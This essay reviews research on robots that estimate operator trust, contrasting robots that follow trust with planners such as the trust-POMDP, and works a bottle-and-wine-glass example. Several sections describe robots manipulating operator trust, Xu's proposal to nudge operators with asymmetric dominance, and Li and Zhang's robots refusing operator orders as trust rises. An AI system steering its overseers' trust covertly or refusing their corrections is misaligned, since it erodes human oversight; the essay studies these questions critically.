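# Operator trust in human-robot teams: a signal for the robot to follow or a state for it to manage

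## Two uses for an estimate of the operator's trust

Many robots work under the supervision of an operator, who watches and can step in or take over. The robot might be a drone searching a hillside, a rover mapping a damaged building or an arm clearing a table. How well the two work together depends on the robot's skill and on how willing the operator is to let it work without interruption. An operator who trusts the robot too little will interrupt it when it would have succeeded alone, while one who trusts it too much may let it cause damage they could have prevented.

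Engineers have built robots that estimate how far their operators trust them, and the robots use the estimate in two ways. Some adapt to it, doing more on their own when trust is high and handing back control or moving more cautiously when it drops. Others also predict how each possible action would change the operator's trust, and choose actions partly for that effect. Adapting to trust can mean deferring to an operator who is wrong about the robot, and choosing actions to change trust can mean manipulating the operator. How serious these risks are depends on distinctions that the everyday word "trust" tends to blur.

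### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most work in this field uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define it as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) and *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) both quote this definition. Vulnerability matters because letting a robot try a task requires no trust if its mistakes have no consequences for the operator.

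Reliance is something the operator does, such as letting the robot act or taking its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this scheme, so it influences reliance but does not determine it. Circumstances often get in the way. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

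Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do. Over-trust exceeds the robot's abilities, and under-trust (Lee and See write "distrust") falls short of them. Their review opens with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust is therefore not a goal in itself. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) makes this point to designers who build robots to explain their own behaviour and count it a success when trust goes up.

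Trust can also be about right overall but wrong in the situations that matter. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it tracks a machine's separate abilities. Sanneman and Shah imagine a semi-autonomous car that has learned mostly from highway driving and copes less well in cities. An operator who trusts that car equally everywhere may be well calibrated on the highway but trust it too much in the city.

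Researchers do not fully agree on what calibration requires. Lee and See define it as a match between the level of trust and the level of capability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter, causal definition, in which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who reaches the right level of trust for a bad reason, such as a lucky run or a rigged demonstration, meets the first definition but not the second. The same could be true of an operator whose trust the robot tries to adjust.

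### Why the robot has to infer trust

Trust is an attitude, and no sensor can measure it directly. Researchers can give laboratory participants a questionnaire, but this works badly in the field. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) point out that frequent or mentally taxing self-reports can disrupt the work. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) consider search and rescue, and leave survey pop-ups out of their framework because nobody would welcome them on a dangerous mission. The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it is the operator's behaviour: how often they override the robot, how closely they watch it, and which jobs they hand over. Trust is in this sense a latent state, a variable that affects what happens but can only be inferred from its effects.

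Inferring trust from takeovers is shaky because trust and reliance are different things. An operator may take over because they doubt the robot, because they are bored, or because doing it by hand is quicker. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a system's predictions. A robot that estimates trust by counting takeovers has the same problem, since it records reliance and assumes that trust was the cause.

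### Acting on something hidden

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard tool for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it with a robot navigating a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. These probabilities over possible situations are the robot's belief state. The robot updates them by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. A policy gives an action for every belief state.

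A designer specifies a POMDP by listing the possible states, actions and observations, and giving the probability of each new state after each action and of each observation in each state. The designer also assigns a numerical reward to each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, use a classic toy problem in which an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure and −100 for finding the tiger. The agent may also listen for the tiger, which has a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. At even odds, opening a door is worth −45 on average. After the agent listens once, opening the other door is still worth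 −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the same answer both times, that answer is about 97% likely to be right, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. A good policy therefore accepts a small penalty to gather information before it acts.

A robot that works in front of an operator changes the operator's trust while learning about it, whereas listening in the tiger problem leaves the tiger where it is. A POMDP needs no extension to handle this. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. So once a designer models trust as a hidden state, with a rule for how the robot's successes and failures change it, the robot can earn reward by changing the operator's trust, just as it can by moving a wine glass.

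### The follower and the planner

Trust and reliance form a loop. *More Than a Feeling*, a paper on people's trust in robots, describes how trust influences the way people behave towards automation, and how what the automation does feeds back into trust. Every supervised robot is part of this loop, even if its designers didn't consider it. The two designs differ in how much of the loop the robot takes into account when choosing an action.

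A trust follower estimates the operator's trust and maps the estimate to an action. Webb and Hunt describe such rules, which a team would agree on before a mission. Where trust is low and the moral stakes are high, as with an unreliable drone near civilians, control shifts towards the human. Where trust is high and the stakes are low, as with a slow rover in an empty building, the robot may run with full autonomy. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, built robots that behave more conservatively when they lose the supervisor's trust. Xu wants them to restore good teamwork, so a follower need not be indifferent to trust. But the robot responds to a loss that has already happened, without forecasting how each possible action would affect later trust.

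A trust planner does make that forecast, and it needs two more parts, which Guo and colleagues name. A trust dynamics model predicts how trust changes after each success, failure or intervention. A trust-behaviour model predicts how likely the operator is to rely on the robot at each level of trust. With both models, the robot can compare whole sequences of actions, including those whose early steps bring little reward and are worthwhile only because the operator later lets the robot do more (or less). Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built such a planner in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), with trust as the hidden state of a POMDP.

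In symbols, let $x$ be the visible state of the task and $b$ the robot's belief about the operator's trust. A follower applies some rule $a = f(x, b)$. A planner picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$R(x, b, a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[V(x', b')\right]$$

where $R$ is the expected reward of the present step, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $V$ is the best expected total from the next step onwards. The terms $x'$ and $b'$ are the task state and the belief about trust that follow from $a$, and it is through $b'$ that later trust enters the decision. Without the $V$ term, what remains is a myopic policy, which maximises the immediate result and ignores effects on later steps. A follower can be myopic in exactly this sense, taking whatever action pays best at the present level of trust.

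The solution to a POMDP is a rule that assigns an action to each belief, so at run time both the planner and the follower may look up their actions in a table. They differ in how those tables were made, because only the planner's was computed from a model of how the robot's actions affect the operator's trust. If the designers discovered that nothing the robot does affects that trust, they would have to recompute the planner's table but would have no reason to change the follower's.

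Some proposals combine the two uses. Webb and Hunt's framework reduces the robot's autonomy when trust falls short of what a task requires. It also includes actions that build trust and actions that lower it, such as a timely warning that a job may exceed the robot's abilities.

### An illustration: the bottle and the wine glass

The difference is easiest to see in an example small enough to work by hand. The rewards below come from a table-clearing task in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The operator's probabilities and the rule for how trust changes are invented for illustration.

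A robot must clear a sealed bottle and a wine glass, in either order. When it reaches for an object, the operator either allows the attempt or clears it themselves.

| | Bottle | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −9 |
| Operator takes it | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a low-trust operator allows the attempt | 1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a high-trust operator allows the attempt | 1 | 0.9 |

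Chen and colleagues give a success by the robot a higher reward than a takeover because it saves the operator effort. Breaking the glass is the worst outcome. Dropping the bottle carries no penalty because the operator can pick it up, so the operator always lets the robot try the bottle.

Trust has only two levels here. It becomes high if the robot clears the bottle and low if the robot drops it. The glass needs no such rule, because the operator will let the robot clear the bottle whatever has happened to the glass. This simplifies how people's trust changes. Williams and colleagues cite the common pattern in which trust is "quick to lose, slow to gain", and a wary person would want to see the robot clear more than one bottle. The example also assumes that performance with a bottle changes the operator's mind about a glass, which means that trust has low functional specificity.

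The robot can estimate the operator's trust from their response when it goes for the glass. Suppose it initially considers high and low trust equally likely. If the operator allows it to go for the glass, the probability of high trust rises to 75%; if the operator takes over, that probability falls to 12.5%. The operator always responds the same way to the bottle, so that response provides no information about trust. To exclude estimation errors, both cases below start with a correct estimate.

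If the robot succeeds with probability $p$ when it attempts the glass, an attempt that the operator allows is worth $3p - 9(1 - p) = 12p - 9$ on average. Leaving the glass to the operator is worth 0, so the robot should attempt it only when $p$ is above 0.75.

In Case A the robot never fails, and the operator starts with low trust. An attempt at the glass would be worth 3, but the operator will prevent it seven times in ten, which is under-trust.

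In Case B the robot handles bottles well but drops the glass nine times in ten, a failure rate that Chen and colleagues also used in simulation. The operator starts with high trust and nine times in ten will let the robot attempt the glass. This is over-trust, because an attempt is worth −7.8.

The 75% threshold depends on how heavily the reward table penalises breaking the glass. A penalty of 27 would raise it to 90%, and a penalty of 2 would lower it to 40%. Chen and colleagues specified their rewards by hand and acknowledge that this may be difficult in practice. The two designs differ in who decides how much the operator should trust the robot. A follower takes the operator's judgement as given, for better or worse. With a planner, the rewards determine the preferred level of trust, so the person who wrote them has in effect decided, and the operator may never learn what level the robot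 was steering them toward.

In both cases the operator's trust is wrong. A robot that acts on that trust also acts on the operator's mistakes. If it tries to correct them instead, it has to be right about its own abilities and make the correction in a way the operator would accept.

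## The case for following the operator's trust

The argument for building a trust follower starts from the claim that the operator should judge the robot. The operator knows what the job is for, can notice problems that the robot's sensors miss, and has to live with the result. If the operator starts to doubt the robot, the robot has a reason to do less or work differently, even if nobody can yet say what went wrong. Xu compares the robot to a conscientious junior assistant who notices that the lead engineer has stopped delegating work and tries to do better.

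Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014) point out in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric* that designers also cannot determine in advance what will earn an operator's trust. One operator wants a robot to cross a city quickly, and another wants it to stay well clear of every obstacle. An operator who usually wants speed will want care if the load is hazardous, and a cautious one may want speed in an emergency.

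A follower is easier to design than a planner because it needs no theory of how to change a person's mind. Errors in its trust estimate also tend to do little harm. A robot that underestimates trust slows down unnecessarily, while one that overestimates it carries on as it would have anyway, and the operator can still step in. With Xu's robots the operator can always do so, because a switch in the control system gives the supervisor's commands priority over the robot's own.

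### Estimating trust every three seconds

Xu's thesis, written at McGill University under Gregory Dudek, describes the most fully developed example of a robot that follows its operator's trust. The robot uses a camera to steer along a boundary such as a coastline, a road or the edge of a forest. The supervisor watches the same camera view and can take over the steering with a gamepad.

Xu's estimator, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model or OPTIMo, treats trust as a number between 0 and 1. It keeps a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities every three seconds in two steps. It first predicts how trust should have moved, given how well the robot has just performed. The expected trust at step $k$ is

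$$\mu_k = t_{k-1} + \omega_b + \omega_p\, p_k + \omega_d\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

where $t_{k-1}$ is the previous level of trust and $p_k$ is the robot's present performance, judged by how often its own software fails to produce a steering command. The weights $\omega$ differ from person to person. They capture a constant drift, the effect of present performance and the effect of a change in performance.

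OPTIMo then compares the prediction with what the supervisor did. The probability of a takeover depends on the level of trust, whether trust has just dropped, how readily the person generally intervenes, and whether the task has just changed. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the levels of trust that make the supervisor's behaviour likely. This partly accounts for takeovers that happen for reasons other than doubt. If the supervisor takes over because the robot has to switch from the coast to a road, the estimate of trust need not fall. But the software needs a signal that the task has changed, and it has no such signal for boredom.

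OPTIMo also uses direct reports. Participants pressed buttons to indicate whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and filled in a short trust scale after each session. Xu admits that regular button presses add to the mental strain of supervising.

For one participant, the model learned that three seconds of good performance raised expected trust by 0.0064, a first failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds of failure lowered it by another 0.0089. The model also predicted a 99.6% chance that this person would take over when their trust was steady at 0.8, a level that sounds high. A single cut-off for all supervisors would have been badly wrong for this participant.

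Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people, training a model for each on their first five sessions and predicting the trust they reported after each of the next five. The typical error (root mean squared) was 0.16 when the model updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. Neighbouring labels on the trust scale were about 0.2 apart, so the typical error with three-second updates was most of one label. A personalised version of an older regression model did much worse, with an error of 0.32 using only data available while the robot was running. A regression pooled over all participants reached 0.14, but it needed a measure of performance that a robot in the field would lack.

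The 0.16 figure has two limitations. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with reported trust for only a third of the participants, although significance is hard to reach with five reports per person. Participants also reported their trust only between sessions, so there is no direct check on the estimates within a session, which are the ones a robot following the operator's trust would act on. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) also argues that dynamic Bayesian networks, which include OPTIMo, do not mathematically account for how trust stabilizes as a person keeps working with the same robot. It proposes a model based on the beta distribution instead.

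### Slowing down after a loss of trust

Xu's robot acts on the estimate through a rule named Trust-Aware Conservative Control, or TACtiC. The rule calculates a "trust shift" by comparing the present estimate with the last five, which cover 15 seconds. If trust has just fallen, the shift is the present estimate minus the highest of those five. If trust has just risen, it is the present estimate minus the lowest. For example, if the last five estimates were 0.70, 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69, and the present one is 0.68, the trust shift is 0.68 − 0.71 = −0.03.

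Whether a trust shift of −0.03 matters depends on the supervisor. Xu finds the largest drop in trust during each period when a person took over in their training data, and uses the median of these drops as that person's threshold. A loss of trust therefore counts as serious if it resembles the losses that made this person step in before. Once the shift passes the threshold, the robot slows down and smooths its steering until trust has recovered by a second amount, also specific to that person.

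Slowing down gives the robot and the supervisor more time to react. It also makes the robot look hesitant, which Xu expects will prompt the supervisor to help. Since the supervisor then corrects whatever is wrong, the designers don't need a separate detector for each kind of fault.

Xu tested this with 46 people who supervised a simulated drone. Each worked with three robots in random order, without knowing which was which. A strongly conservative robot slowed to 60% of its speed when trust fell, a mildly conservative one slowed to 80%, and a baseline robot ignored trust. All three learned from the supervisor's corrections, so the baseline was already a capable partner.

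On average, both trust-aware robots covered more of the target area than the baseline and needed fewer takeovers, but none of the differences on individual measures was significant. Xu then compared how the three robots ranked for each participant. The mild robot ranked first for both objective efficiency (coverage and takeovers) and subjective efficiency (perceived collaboration and trust), but only the subjective result was significant (p = 0.003, against 0.061 for the objective one). The strongly conservative robot earned the least trust of the three. Many participants recognised that it was trying to cooperate but were frustrated by how slow it was.

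Twelve of the participants then rode in the passenger seat of a self-driving research vehicle on a 1 km gravel course at the Canadian Space Agency, supervising it as the mild robot and as the baseline. The mild robot finished faster on average, and people trusted it more and rated it as more collaborative, but they took over about as often with both. None of these differences was significant, in the separate measures or in the rankings (p = 0.56 for objective efficiency and 0.25 for subjective). OPTIMo's error rose to 0.21, since it had learned each person's habits from the drone simulator. Xu suspects people were more cautious inside a vehicle worth over a million dollars. Only four of the twelve were willing to let it reach its top speed of 20 km/h.

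Xu reads the field trial as support for the earlier study. The results agree, but a trial with 12 people can't establish much. Together, the two studies give fair evidence that people like a robot that eases off when they lose confidence, provided it doesn't ease off too much. The evidence that the work itself goes better with such a robot is weak.

### Following in order to be trusted

Xu accurately calls these machines "trust-seeking robots", since they react to lost trust in order to win it back. *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots*, which describes the project before its parts were combined, sets the more ambitious goal of teams that are "maximally trusting and efficient". That goal does not account for over-trust, which Xu's thesis leaves to future work.

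TACtiC is still a follower, but it is close to being a planner. OPTIMo already contains both a trust dynamics model and a trust-behaviour model, but uses them only to estimate the supervisor's current trust. Xu proposes merging estimation and behaviour in an influence diagram, a type of probabilistic model that includes decisions and their payoffs. A robot that chose its actions this way could become a planner.

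Another of Xu's suggestions moves further from the idea of the operator as judge. Some participants kept taking over even though the robot was doing very well. Xu would like robots to detect this and persuade such people to stop, perhaps with techniques from behavioural economics such as asymmetric dominance. In asymmetric dominance, people come to prefer one of two options when someone adds a third that is plainly worse than that one.

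### Changing behaviour until the interruptions stop

Floyd and colleagues use a much simpler estimate, which assumes only one thing about the operator's mind, that people interrupt robots they are unhappy with. The robot keeps a running score for its current way of working. Completed commands raise the score, and failed or interrupted ones lower it. Each command has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on what the robot did, so an interruption for slowness would count for less than one for injuring somebody.

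In the experiments, the robot kept its current behaviour permanently if the score reached +5. If the score fell to −5, the robot switched to another behaviour and started a new score. The score doesn't show what the operator disliked, so the robot has to search. It can make small random changes to the rejected behaviour that lasted longest, or it can look up earlier searches that began with similar rejections and try the behaviour that eventually worked.

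Floyd and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated operators and a simulated vehicle that had to drive between two points. The vehicle could choose among 20 speeds and 20 distances to keep from obstacles. One operator nearly always interrupted slow journeys but rarely minded collisions, one had the opposite preferences, and one objected to both slow journeys and collisions. Random search tried about 20 behaviours on average before it satisfied the operator who wanted speed, and 27 for the one who objected to both. When the vehicle could use its memory of earlier searches, the averages fell below two.

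The scheme learns what each operator will tolerate, including behaviour an operator should not tolerate. In Floyd and colleagues' companion paper, *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, the vehicle never settled on a distance of less than 0.4 metres from obstacles with the operator who cared about safety, but it sometimes settled on 0.1 metres with the operator who cared about speed. The score also cannot distinguish an operator who accepts collisions from one who hasn't noticed them, since neither interrupts. Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks will have to deal with operators who let a robot carry on when it is performing poorly.

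These experiments used simulated operators, so they show only that the search works if operators behave as the simulation assumes. They also leave open whether a robot that learns by trial and error might influence trust without planning to.

### Trust as permission to refuse

Xu's robot always obeys the supervisor, however much the supervisor trusts it. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) use trust to decide whether the robot obeys at all. They consider a search-and-rescue team in which only the robots can sense a gas leak, so the human may send a robot to one building when the robot's own reasoning favours another that is about to explode. Li and Zhang define the robot's autonomy as $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that it follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning. A robot with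 an autonomy of 0.9 obeys such an instruction one time in ten. They set autonomy in proportion to trust.

The robot estimates trust from the message log alone, because the human may be far away. In a practice phase, participants work with one robot that usually obeys and one that usually refuses, and rate their trust in each. The software uses these data to learn how each participant's trust affects the messages they send, such as whether more trust means fewer requests for a status report. During the mission, it uses Bayes' rule to find the trust levels that best explain the latest messages.

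Li and Zhang suggest that in dangerous settings the robot should use a pessimistic estimate of the operator's trust. Suppose the robot gives a 75% chance that trust is 0.9 and a 25% chance that it is 0.3. The average is 0.75, but a cautious robot could consider only the worst quarter of the possibilities and use 0.3. This protects the team if the robot has misread the operator, but not if the operator's trust really is 0.9 and is too high.

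Li and Zhang argue that a robot that only follows low trust invites disuse and micromanagement, and wastes its own abilities. Their robots match autonomy to trust in stable periods. At the start of a mission, or after something has damaged trust, the robots also try to repair it, for example by explaining a refusal or giving the estimated probability of danger.

In a study with 16 students, teams whose robots both updated their autonomy and repaired trust avoided the explosion in almost every trial. They did significantly better than teams whose robots kept a fixed level of autonomy, set from the trust that participants reported after practice. The students also sent fewer commands to the new robots, and all 16 preferred them. But because the robots did both, the study does not show which of the two helped. Li and Zhang credit repair, which raised people's low initial trust and let the robots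 keep a high level of autonomy. If they are right, the experiment is better evidence for changing trust than for following it.

Two of the 16 also wanted a manual override, which shows how far this scheme has moved from leaving the operator in charge. An operator can trust a robot in general and still want it to obey a particular order, but under this scheme that general trust makes the robot more likely to refuse. An operator who trusts the robot too much has lost the usual means of correcting the mistake.

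### What the newest estimators can do

Williams and colleagues built a more transparent trust estimator than OPTIMo. It uses a linear equation in which the next level of trust depends on the present level and the system's recent performance. The coefficients differ depending on whether performance is above or below the person's expectations, so exceeding expectations and falling short of them can change trust by different amounts. Models with a single set of coefficients cannot represent this difference.

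Fifty-one people supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. They set how widely the robots spread out, trading speed against reliable detection, while solving subtraction problems. They also reported changes in their trust in 5% increments. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to one session and tested it on the next.

The participants fell into three groups. Most (59%) were "ambivalent", with trust that rose and fell at similar rates. About a third (33%) were "pessimistic", with trust that fell quickly and returned slowly. The remaining 8% were "optimistic" and showed the reverse, but this was roughly four people, too few to say much about. Models fitted to individuals sometimes did worse on the second session than models fitted to the pessimistic or optimistic group, because people changed between sessions and the individual models had overfitted the first.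 It may therefore be enough to identify a new operator's group.

This would spare operators a good deal of questioning, but it would also make the robot's behaviour depend on the operator's disposition as well as its own record. Under a pessimistic operator, a robot would go on doing little for some time after it had recovered from a fault, while the same robot with the same record would do more for someone else. Williams and colleagues next plan to have the system guide the supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level, rather than only follow it.

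### The arithmetic of deference

Better estimates of trust would not remove the harm of following an operator who is wrong. The example of the bottle and the wine glass shows this, because the robot there knows the operator's trust exactly. Suppose a robot that follows trust starts with the glass, since it is worth more than the bottle. It attempts the glass only when trust is high and otherwise hands it over. In Chen and colleagues' version of the task, the robot that ignored trust also started with the glass.

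In Case A the robot never fails and the operator's trust is low. The follower hands over the glass for 0 points and clears the bottle for 1, so it scores 1 out of a possible 4. If it had reached for the glass, the operator would have allowed it three times in ten, so the follower's restraint accounts for 0.9 of the missing 3 points on average. The other 2.1 are lost because the wary operator would have stopped it.

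In Case B the robot drops the glass nine times in ten and trust is high. The follower attempts the glass, and the operator allows this nine times in ten. The expected result is 0.9 × (−7.8) = −7.02 for the glass and 1 for the bottle, or −6.02 in total. Handing over the glass would have given a total of 1.

The follower does well when the operator's trust matches the robot's reliability. With a reliable robot and high trust, its expected score is 3.7 points. With an unreliable robot and low trust, it hands over the glass and scores 1, the best available.

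### Safety floors and competence checks

Designers of followers have two answers to Case B. One is a safety floor, a limit that no amount of trust can lift. Floyd and colleagues could have removed every clearance below 0.4 metres from the vehicle's options, and the operator who wanted speed would have had to accept the limit. A floor is easy to inspect because it doesn't depend on any estimate. But it applies even when the operator has a good reason to want an exception. A rule against carrying glasses would avoid the loss in Case B, but a reliable robot would also give up the 2.7 points it expects from the glass when trust is high.

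The other answer is for the robot to check its own competence as well as the operator's trust. It estimates its chance of success and attempts the glass only if this is above 75%, the break-even point under these rewards. The table gives the expected total for both objects if the robot's estimate is correct, and includes a robot that ignores trust and uses only the competence check.

| | Follower | Follower with competence check | Competence check alone |
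|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails, low trust (Case A) | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Never fails, high trust | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Drops the glass 9 times in 10, low trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drops the glass 9 times in 10, high trust (Case B) | −6.02 | 1 | 1 |

The check fixes Case B completely because it can stop a robot from doing as much as the operator would allow. It doesn't help in Case A because it can't give the robot permission that the operator withholds. The last column shows a bigger problem for following trust, which is that a robot that knows its own abilities perfectly does at least as well by ignoring the operator's trust and letting the operator stop it.

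Following a wary operator makes sense, then, if the operator may know something that the robot doesn't. Suppose the robot's check says that it can carry the glass, but there is a probability $q$ that the check is wrong and the robot will really drop the glass nine times in ten. Reaching for it in front of a low-trust operator is worth

$$0.3\,[\,3(1-q) - 7.8q\,] = 0.9 - 3.24q$$

This is positive only if $q$ is below about 28%. If the penalty for breaking the glass were 27 points instead of 9, the limit would be about 11%. So the robot should defer when an operator's doubts are right fairly often, even if they are usually wrong. The calculation also leaves out the annoyance of having to stop a robot repeatedly, which is another reason for the robot to hold back.

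Accepting these replies means giving up part of the original argument, because with a floor or a competence check the operator is no longer the only judge of how much the robot should do. Somebody has to set the floor or vouch for the robot's estimate of its own competence. The operator's position is still fairly secure, since both measures can only make the robot do less, and whatever it leaves undone goes back to the operator.

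Under-trust is a harder problem for a follower. In Case A, the operator comes to trust the robot when it clears the bottle without trouble, but by then the operator has already carried the glass. The follower's rule gives the robot no reason to clear the bottle first.

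## The case for planning over trust

In Case A the robot never fails and the operator starts with low trust. A planner would clear the bottle first. This earns 1 point, and seeing it done raises the operator's trust. The operator will then let the robot attempt the glass nine times in ten, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, for an expected total of 3.7 out of a possible 4. Reaching for the glass first has an expected score of only 1.9, and the follower, which hands over the glass, scores 1.

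The robot has the same skill in either order, so the extra 1.8 points come entirely from timing. In the planner's objective, starting with the bottle is worth 1 point now and 2.7 later, while starting with the glass is worth 0.9 now and 1 later. A myopic robot that accounted for the chance of being stopped would also start with the bottle, but only because 1 happens to be slightly more than 0.9. If a low-trust operator allowed the glass four times in ten instead of three, the myopic robot would start with the glass and its expected total would be 2.2 points, while the planner's would still be 3.7.

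Designers who favour planning argue from cases like this one that operators' trust is often wrong, especially early on, when they have seen little of the robot. Chen and colleagues watched inexperienced participants stop a fully capable robot from moving a wine glass because they were afraid it would break. Everything the robot does then changes that trust, whether or not anyone planned it. A robot that follows the operator's trust and hands over every difficult job withholds the evidence that might have changed a wary operator's mind, so trust stays low and the robot's abilities go unused.

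A robot cannot avoid influencing its operator's trust. This is a good argument against ignoring that influence, but a weaker one for letting the robot decide how much trust to aim for, because it doesn't settle who should make that decision.

Clearing the bottle is also poor evidence that the robot can handle a glass. The robot in Case B drops nine glasses in ten, yet it would earn the same trust by clearing the bottle. In Case A, the operator's trust ends up roughly right only because the robot happens to be good at both jobs.

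### A POMDP with trust inside it

Chen and colleagues built a working planner from this argument, the trust-POMDP. In their task, the robot helps clear a table that holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The bottles and the glass have the same rewards as in the worked example. The reward for the can is 2 if the robot clears it and −4 if the robot drops it.

Whether the operator intervenes or lets the robot attempt an action could depend on everything that has happened so far. That history grows with every step, so planning over all possible histories soon becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues therefore summarize the history with a single number, the operator's trust. The state of the POMDP is a pair $(x, \theta)$, where $x$ lists the objects still on the table and $\theta$ is trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot can see $x$ but has to infer $\theta$.

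The trust dynamics model is a linear Gaussian system:

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e^2)$$

Here $e$ is the event that just happened, such as "the robot cleared a bottle" or "the operator took the glass". Each kind of event has its own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$. The average new level of trust is $\alpha_e\theta_t + \beta_e$, and $\sigma_e$ allows for variation around it. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.7$ for a success, trust would rise on average from 3 to 3.4, but from 6 only to 6.1. In the fitted model, too, successes raise trust more when it is low, and failures reduce it more when it is high. When the operator intervenes, trust stays about the same or falls slightly.

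The trust-behaviour model has two stages. Trust first determines how likely the operator thinks the robot is to succeed with object $j$, and that expectation then determines whether they let it try:

$$m_j = S(g_j\,\theta + h_j), \qquad P(\text{allow}) = S\big(m_j\, r^S_j + (1 - m_j)\, r^F_j\big)$$

$S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The rewards for success and failure are $r^S_j$ and $r^F_j$, and the coefficients $g_j$ and $h_j$ are estimated from data. The expression inside the second sigmoid is the average reward the operator expects if they stay put. The reward for stepping in is 0.

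For the glass, this makes the operator's decision very sensitive to their expectations. An operator who gives the robot a 90% chance of success allows the attempt about 86% of the time. This falls to 50% of the time when they give it a 75% chance, and to only 5% when they give it a 50% chance. The formula works less well for the bottle. Because a bottle is worth only 1 point, an operator certain that the robot would succeed would still take the bottle away 27% of the time, which seems too often for a job with nothing at stake.

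The robot keeps a belief $b$, which gives a probability for each of the seven levels of trust. After each step it updates the belief using the operator's choice $a^H$, its own action $a^R$ and the event $e$:

$$b'(\theta') \propto \sum_{\theta} p(\theta' \mid \theta, e)\; P(a^H \mid x, a^R, \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

The first two factors serve the same purposes as the two steps in Xu's OPTIMo. One predicts how trust has changed, and the other takes the operator's actions into account.

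The robot maximizes the expected sum of the team's rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99. Trust is not part of the rewards, so the robot builds trust only when doing so should improve how the table gets cleared. If the operator's choices did not affect the outcome, the best policy would ignore trust.

### What the model learned from 222 people

Chen and colleagues estimated both models from an online study of 222 people, after excluding nine others who failed an attention check or left incomplete data. Each participant saw the reward table, watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, and chose each time whether to step in. Participants rated their trust before the task and after every object, using four questions on topics such as how much they could count on the robot. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it failed with high probability.

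To test whether trust helped predict people's choices, Chen and colleagues fitted a second model in which the operator's expectation of success for each object never changes. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model accounts for the data, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it, so the observed choices were about 20 times more probable under the model with trust.

The gain of 3.03 in log-likelihood overstates the advantage of the model with trust, because that model has two coefficients per object where its rival has one, and extra coefficients nearly always improve a fit. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each coefficient, so the three extra ones would cancel almost the whole gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the low log-likelihoods of both models to the large differences between people. In their data, interventions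 on the glass fell sharply only when trust was at its maximum.

The study gives only weak evidence that trust, as the questionnaire measures it, predicts when people will step in. A planner could still do well with such a model, because it only has to rank the available actions correctly.

### A robot that never fails

Chen and colleagues then tested the planner in two experiments with a robot that succeeded at every attempt. They compared the planner with a myopic robot, which used the model without trust and took objects in order of reward, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The planner estimated trust from the interaction, not from the questionnaire scores. It usually began with the bottles and left the glass until last.

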